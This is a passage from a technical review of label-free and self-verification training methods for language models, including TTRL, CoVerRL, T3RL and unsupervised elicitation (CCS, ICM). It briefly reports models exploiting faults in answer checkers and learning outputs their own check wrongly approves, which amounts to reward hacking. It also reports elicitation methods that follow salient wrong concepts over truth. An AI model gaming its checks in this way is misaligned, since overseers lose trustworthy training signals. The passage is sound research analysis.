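The procedure is circular because the vote decides which verdicts earn a reward. If a wrong majority passes step 2, step 4 rewards the model for approving it. Training can still improve the judge if majority answers are right more often than rare ones across all the questions. The errors on individual questions may then partly cancel, as they do when a model learns to solve problems from wrong votes.

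In a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the judge rejected about 22% of the wrong answers at the start and nearly 50% later, while rejecting about 5% of the right ones throughout. Under TTRL, about 70% of the pseudo-labels were right. With these numbers, the formula above gives a label accuracy of 74% at the start and 82% later. Pan and colleagues report a rise from 75% to 88%, so the model's majority answers probably improved as well. Some of the rise comes from dropping questions, since the filter never replaces a wrong label with a right one.

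For comparison, Pan and colleagues also filtered by vote share, dropping questions whose leading answer fell below a threshold of either 10% or 20% of the votes. This improved the labels at first, but the advantage disappeared as training concentrated the votes on fewer answers. The trained judge still rejected around 40% of the wrong answers with a vote share above 20%, which either threshold would have kept.

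CoVerRL's reported gains over TTRL, averaged over four benchmarks, are 5.7, 5.9 and 4.7 points for the three models when they can check and revise their answers during the test. On first attempts, the gains are 3.8, 3.2 and 2.7 points. CoVerRL also used a higher upper clipping limit than TTRL, which could have helped by itself. But without judge training, and with the other components kept, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 33.4% on first attempts, hardly more than TTRL's 33.1% and well below the full method's 36.9%. Removing only the filter gave 34.6%.

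The judge can also fail completely. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by combining majority voting with PAG, an existing method for training a model to verify and revise its solutions. The model came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong, and its accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They blame an imbalance in the training data, because the solutions to approve resemble one another while those to reject vary widely. CoVerRL avoids this by using equal numbers of each. But the PAG run also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

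In another run, the researchers switched off Qwen3-1.7B-Base's extended reasoning mode. Within 100 steps, its judgements shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and became less accurate. The reward depends only on the verdict and its format, so training did not directly reward the model for writing out its reasoning.

The skill did transfer to solutions the model had not written. On RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge responses, the Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0, and both Qwen models gained about 10 points.

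### Self-verification on arithmetic puzzles

A model can judge its own answers much more easily in Countdown, because each answer is an expression that anyone can evaluate, whereas a final answer of 42 to a competition problem includes no evidence that it is right. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to judge whether the expression used each number once and reached the target.

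In self-verification, the training reward was the model's own verdict. A separate program that computes the true result supplied the reward in a comparison run and measured accuracy in all runs. The paper calls the verdict the reward "used during training", although one sentence could suggest that the program also supplied the reward for self-verification. Reward accuracy, the agreement between the verdict and the program, fell during training, which could not have happened if the program had supplied both sides of that comparison.

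It fell at around step 200, when the model was apparently learning to write expressions that its own check wrongly approved. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. Both models finished well ahead of versions trained on average log-probability.

He and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning and not exploiting its own check. The rising share of correct expressions supports the claim that it was learning. The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence about the check, because even a judge that approved everything would agree with the program more often as the expressions improved. Still, the verdicts must have contained some useful information, since identical rewards would have produced no update.

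He et al. tried two versions of the second prompt. One listed four conditions and asked for a verdict. The other also told the model not to look for a new solution, to reject empty or non-mathematical answers immediately, and to evaluate the expression numerically. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the more detailed prompt. The instruct variant of the same model learned with both, rising from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. He et al. conclude that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions, which the instruct model had acquired in earlier training.

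They class self-verification as an external reward, but only the rules of the puzzle are external. The model applies those rules itself and can misapply them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from its own check when the check is purely mechanical, such that a calculator could do it without error. It gives little reason to expect the same on problems where checking a solution takes as much insight as finding it.

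### Checking with code

T3RL, the method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, checks answers by running code. For each sample, a second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short Python program to compute the answer. If the program's output matches the sample's answer, the sample counts as verified and gets five votes instead of one. Training then rewards the answer with the most votes.

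T3RL counts each sample confirmed by the code as five votes. In the eight-sample example, 42 has three samples and 36 has two. If the code confirms one of the 36s and none of the 42s, 36 wins by six votes to three. If it confirms one of each, 42 wins by seven to six. When 42 has seven samples and 36 has one, even a perfect verifier can't change the label, because a confirmed 36 gets five votes against seven. T3RL never withholds a label. If the code confirms none of the samples, the unweighted vote decides the label, and the program's own result doesn't enter the vote.

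A larger weight would let a single verified sample overturn a bigger majority, but it would also make a mistaken verification more damaging. The researchers tried weights of 2, 5, 10 and infinity, which ignores unverified samples, and 5 gave the best accuracy, which they needed gold labels to measure.

The first column of the next table shows how often the majority of 64 votes was wrong for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures for AIME 2024 and MATH-500 come from Zuo and colleagues. The AMC figure comes from He and colleagues. They label it AIME 2024, but the scores after training that they list beside it are the TTRL paper's AMC scores, so the table lists it under AMC. The last column is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

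| Benchmark | Wrong majorities | Labels changed by verification | Pass@1, TTRL → T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 34% | 12.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| AMC | 50% | 10.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 5.4% | 15.8% → 20.8% |

Verification changed the fewest labels on the hardest problems, where the most labels were wrong. This makes sense because extra votes can help a correct answer only if at least one sample contains it, and few samples do on hard problems.

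The largest gain nevertheless came on AIME 2024. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 31.6%, which is one and a half problems out of 30. The TTRL scores in the table also come from the TTRL paper, not from a new run under the same conditions. Averaged over the three benchmarks, T3RL beat TTRL by 1.5 to 2.9 points on each of five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. T3RL with 16 samples per question also scored higher on AIME 2024 than TTRL with 64.

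Running code accounts for only part of the benefit of using a verifier. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% when it judged solutions without running code, and to 20.8% with code execution. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was 20.0% without code execution and 21.7% with it. The larger verifier's advantage comes from outside the model being trained, so the method is no longer purely self-training when it uses that verifier.

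Kang (2026), in *T1*, also found that tools help small models verify solutions, but used the tools to select answers without further training. With this method, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on MATH.

Which model uses the tool also matters. In the T3RL experiments, letting the model in training run code while solving problems, then voting on the results, did worse than plain TTRL. The paper suggests that faulty code added a new source of error, which the vote then reinforced.

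Python does the arithmetic correctly, but the verifier can still give it the wrong calculation. Suppose a problem asks for the probability of drawing two aces from a full deck without replacement. The correct answer is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1/221. A verifier that treats the draws as independent will compute (4/52)², or 1/169, and confirm every sample that made the same mistake. T3RL instructs the verifier not to trust the solution and to work from the problem statement where possible. That reduces the risk of copying an error, but it doesn't help if the verifier would make the same error on its own.

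A verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters failed to follow these instructions. It often wrote a program that printed the answer from the solution it was supposed to check, and such a program confirms any answer. This happened for some samples and not others, and other programs failed to run, so the verifier added noise to the vote. If it had happened for every sample, all the votes would have been multiplied by five and the result would have been the same as without verification. Average accuracy with this verifier was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL.

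### Execution, proofs and held-out text

Some checks do not need a language model to judge the answer. A survey by He and colleagues describes several, and the table adds what each one does not check.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program (*Absolute Zero*) | The program's output on particular inputs | Other inputs, and whether the task means what its author intended |
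| Evaluating an integral numerically (LADDER) | Agreement at the sampled points | Whether this integral answers the original problem |
| Checking a formal proof (AlphaProof) | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Predicting held-out text (RPT) | Agreement with what the author wrote | Whether the text is true |

LADDER trains a model on indefinite integrals, which can be hard to find but are easy to test. For example, suppose the task is to integrate $2x\cos(x^2)$ and the model proposes $x^2\cos(x^2)$. One way to test the proposal is to differentiate it and compare the result with the original function at a point. At $x = 1$, the original function is about 1.08 and the derivative is about −0.60, so the proposal is wrong. The correct answer, $\sin(x^2)$, passes at every point. A wrong answer could match at one point by chance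 but is unlikely to match at several random ones.

Proof checkers such as Lean offer the strongest guarantee, because they verify every logical step. Their weak point is the translation of problems from ordinary language into formal statements. If a translation assumes that a number is both positive and negative, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept the proof. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a program had translated automatically. A faulty translation often does little harm in training, since proving a different true statement is still useful practice. But when the goal is to answer one particular question, as in test-time training, a faulty translation leads to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

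Held-out text is far more plentiful than integrals or formal problems. RPT rewards the model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing text. RLP, a related method, has the model reason before it predicts and rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction. DuPO instead has the model reconstruct the original input from its own output. This tests whether the output preserves enough information about the input, but a wrong output can also preserve it.

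These text-based methods are label-free only in a loose sense. Nobody writes answers especially for them, but they use text that people wrote as the answer key. If the author made a mistake, the model is rewarded for reproducing it, and it gets no reward for a sensible continuation that the author didn't choose.

He and colleagues argue that external checks are the more promising way to scale up training, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. That is true of the checker itself, but a stronger model may be better at finding what the check misses. Egashira and colleagues found that even small models learned to exploit fixed faults in an answer checker. An external check therefore removes the feedback loop in which the model's errors change its own labels, but only for the part of the task that the check covers. The experiment by He and colleagues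 used Countdown, so it doesn't test how far other kinds of check can scale.

### A few gold labels

Gold labels for a small share of the questions are another source of information from outside the model. The CoVerRL, T3RL and Countdown experiments did not mix a few gold labels into the reward, so they don't show how much accuracy this would add. One difficulty is that few batches would contain a labelled question. If 1% of DAPO, or about 174 questions, had gold labels and each step used 16 questions, only about one batch in six would include one. Putting two in every batch would mean using each labelled question 12 or 13 times per pass through the dataset, and the model might then memorise those answers instead of learning from them.

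The same 174 labels could be used to test the check. If 30% of the majority answers were wrong, the set would contain about 52 wrong majorities. That is enough to estimate, to within about 7 points, the share of them that a judge rejects, and so to distinguish a judge that rejects half of them from one that approves nearly everything. The labels would also help in choosing a verification prompt or deciding how much weight to give a verified vote.

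A check can also show which questions are most worth labelling. If 30% of majority answers are wrong, and a judge rejects half of those and 5% of the right ones, as in the later stages of the CoVerRL run, about 81% of the answers it rejects are wrong. A person who labels only the rejected questions would find a wrong majority more than two and a half times as often as one who labels questions at random. They would still miss the mistakes that the judge shares, because it approves those answers.

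## Choosing consistent labels where no answer can be checked

Many judgements, such as whether a claim is true or which of two replies is more helpful, have no final answer that a program could extract, compute or prove. Taking a majority vote among a model's answers to each question separately adds little for these judgements. When a model must answer True or False, its wrong votes all go to one answer instead of splitting among several and losing to the correct one. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning, its next-token probabilities already show which answer would win a large vote.

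The missing information can come from other questions. If a set of claims all depend on the same concept, such as truth or helpfulness, the labels on some claims help predict the labels on the rest. Unsupervised elicitation uses this, instead of gold labels, to get a pretrained model to apply a concept it has already learned. Its methods look for labels that are consistent across questions, but the labels can also be consistent with the wrong concept.

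### Consistent probabilities inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and does the same for "No", which largely removes the difference between the two words themselves. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability $p$ that a statement is true. The loss for each question is

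$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" statement and $x^-$ the "No" statement. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. The loss sorts questions into two groups but does not determine which group means "yes". For the evaluation, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to pick whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

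They expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and let the probe give $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The first term becomes $[h-h]^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The probe's loss is therefore zero even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

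The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Two standard methods that do not use logical consistency failed in the same way.

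Farquhar and colleagues suspect that stricter consistency conditions would not solve the problem. A capable model can represent what other people believe, and a person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to overcome this objection by also requiring that the model can predict each label from the others. An arbitrary division of the questions could have a perfect CCS loss, but it would fail this requirement unless the model could see a pattern in it. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's text predictions instead of its activations. For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the mutual predictability is

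$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each term is the log-probability the model gives to label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other claims and their labels as examples, followed by claim $i$.

Labelling every claim True would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore adds simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one question cannot both be true, or that reply A cannot be better than reply B if B is better than A. If $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the violations, the full score is

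$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

with $\alpha$ between 20 and 50 in the experiments. The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so ICM searches for a good one step by step:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled claims that share a logical rule with labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers more probable after reading the other labelled claims.
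4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to relabel the conflicting pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the search accepts fewer and fewer harmful changes.

The pretrained model then trains on the finished labels for three passes. Unlike in TTRL, updates during this fine-tuning cannot change the labels. But the search has its own feedback loop, because every label it accepts becomes an example that influences later labels.

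### Two consistent labellings of four claims

Consider four claims that answer two questions:

1. Bulls charge because the cape is red. (False)
2. Bulls charge because the cape moves. (True)
3. People use about 10% of their brains. (False)
4. People use nearly all of their brains. (True)

The logical rule is that claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and claims 3 and 4 cannot both be true. Suppose the model predicts each label with probability 0.80 when the labels follow the facts and 0.90 when they follow popular belief. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The scores below use $\alpha = 50$.

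| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Pattern | Probability of each label | Contradictions | Score $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Facts | 0.80 | 0 | −44.6 |
| True, False, True, False | Popular belief | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, True, False | Mixed | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | Always True | 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The bottom row scores highest despite its contradictions. The formula counts each contradiction twice, but the total penalty is only 4 points. ICM also repairs contradictions directly, because Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many of them in place.

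The labelling that follows popular belief scores highest among those without contradictions, although all four of its labels are wrong. If the probabilities 0.80 and 0.90 were swapped, the factually correct labelling would score highest. The score is higher for whichever concept lets the model predict the labels more confidently, whether or not that concept is truth.

Once the labels follow popular belief, the search cannot easily correct them. If it returns to claim 1, the other three labels make True the more probable label, so it does not propose False. More claims of the same kind would not help, because the gap between the two scores grows in proportion to the number of claims.

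ICM can correct isolated mistakes, because a label that fits no shared pattern lowers the score. But a salient wrong concept produces errors that agree across questions, and each makes the others easier to predict. When a model is fine-tuned on such labels, a large batch also doesn't protect against these errors as it does against unrelated ones.

### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four kinds of judgement, mostly with Llama models of 8 or 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca contains pairs of replies to users' requests. The table shows the model's accuracy on new examples after training on each set of labels.

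| Judgement | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which Alpaca reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% | Not reported |

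On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels came from a vote among four. ICM therefore did better than single annotators at predicting what several annotators would prefer as a group, but this does not show that it exceeded human judgement.

The blog task is more relevant to questions that people cannot answer. The gold labels are the bloggers' own statements of their gender, and five annotators who read the posts were right only 60% of the time on the test pairs. ICM's accuracy of about 80% shows that a model can recover a distinction that people mostly miss. But this result may not carry over to tasks on which people hold a strong and mistaken view, since the model might learn that view instead.

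To show a limit of ICM, Wen and colleagues designed a task it could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. Neither the prompt nor the model's prior knowledge linked quality to the sun, so making the labels agree with each other could not reveal the rule.

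Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with gold labels corrupted at random to the same accuracy. The ICM labels always worked better as examples in a prompt. They suggest that ICM's labels more closely match the model's existing concept of the task. Random errors obscure the concept the examples are meant to convey, while ICM's errors may fall mostly on cases the model would mislabel anyway. This helps when the model's concept is nearly right, but it also makes a wrong concept easy to learn.

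The largest experiment used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels, and then trained an assistant to maximise that model's reward. On average, the assistant matched one trained in the same way with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model and not directly with people. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

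### Simpler methods and a theory of coherence

Much of ICM's success on these datasets may not require its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), tried bootstrapping, which takes less compute. The model first labels some examples, then reads those labels in its prompt as it labels more. Bootstrapping combined with the logical rules recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on gold labels. Even prompting with randomly labeled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from prompting with gold labels, presumably because the examples showed the model the task and the expected form of the answer.

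The unsupervised methods nearly matched gold labels with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points with gold labels, but the unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing. Some runs that relabelled examples during training collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels before training prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still did not improve accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that long training on gold labels adds something new to the model, while the other methods only bring out what is already there.

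They also found that gold labels had entered ICM's TruthfulQA experiment through the logical rules. The rules grouped answers to the same question by gold label and required the same label within each group. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers, so all three must get the same label. They cannot all be the biggest city, so that label must be False. This could explain part of ICM's 9-point lead over labels from GPT-4o. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rules in their own TruthfulQA tests for comparison, so those results have the same flaw.

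When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and ended near 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. With Shrivastava and colleagues' prompt, the untrained model scored about 75% on the blog task, compared with about 65% in the original paper, so ICM may have had much less room to improve accuracy than first appeared.

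Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each answer after reading the ones before it. In ICM, the model instead predicts each answer from all the others, so ICM optimises a closely related score. Bootstrapping approximates the same kind of search.

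They show that maximising coherence amounts to preferring answers that the pretrained model can describe briefly. The theory combines this preference with $N$ gold labels through a penalty on a set of answers $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{reg}(\pi) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \mathcal{P}(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi)$ is the probability of the answers under a prior, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The worst-case guarantee is strongest when the prior is closest to the distribution that generated the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution.

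This explains how a model can improve without new labels, but it also limits the theory's guarantee. The penalty is divided by $N$, so there is no finite guarantee without gold labels. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the fully unsupervised version reaches the same result. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the prior, and a model trained on human text may give a popular mistake a higher probability than the truth.

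### A professor's opinion and other salient features

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks make these methods look more reliable than they are. In those benchmarks, no feature is more salient than truth, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models.

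They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy at much lower cost. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM, though both methods use the model's earlier labels to choose later ones.

One dataset paired a correct solution to each GSM8K problem with an incorrect one. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. A method that always agreed with the professor would score 50%, so a method that normally scores 80% would lose 10 points if a third of its labels followed the professor. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of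 the three features.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) had proposed countering such distractions by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. On the problems that included the professor's opinion, this method gave no appreciable improvement over the original normalisation in CCS.

The same kind of failure occurred on more natural data, where stating the desired concept in the prompt was not enough to select it. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better,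 even when the prompt was about sexually explicit comments.

### Rare failures and questions without an answer

A set of labels can also be misleading when one label is very rare. For example, someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands may have thousands of safe commands and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with Ctrl-Z, a collection of ten-command sequences, some of which download and run a dummy malware file. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

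When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Performance was already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length.

Imbalance did not always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, it worked as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but clearly worse when all were right. The first result surprised the researchers because "True" is always the wrong label when every solution is wrong. Subtracting the average activation for each label should therefore remove much of the information about truth along with the information about the word itself.

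The remaining test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct label. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. If $G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure of relative confidence is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

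The measure equals 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% when the political scores all lie close to the average mathematics score. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well. If the two sets had equal averages, a result below 60% would mean that the political scores varied more than four fifths as widely as the mathematical ones.

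The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but came to label all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Those labels are perfectly consistent, since they all follow one simple rule, but the political questions have no right answers to check the rule against.

### Ensembles and easier questions

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. Ensembling combines many probes, in the hope that some track truth even if the most salient feature is something else. Easy-to-hard training trains a probe on gold labels for a task that people can check, in this case comparing numbers, in the hope that the probe also works on harder judgements. The researchers also combined the approaches, for example by training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy gold labels.

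Some ensembles set the sign of each new probe to agree with the current ensemble on most examples. This prevents the probes from cancelling one another, but it lets a feature that most probes share determine the result. Other ensembles give more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons. This gives some outside evidence about which feature is truth, as long as the model represents truth similarly in both tasks.

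These remedies worked in some cases. On LIAR, ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. The ensembles did not have the same success on Civil Comments, where bootstrapped prompting was least affected by the distraction. When most Ctrl-Z examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

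No method did well throughout, so a user would have to know which one suits a particular task, and these experiments needed gold labels to find that out. Testing a method on easy questions with known answers can reveal that it fails even on those, but it cannot show whether, on the hard questions, the model has switched from giving true answers to giving the answers that a professor, a political group or most people believe.
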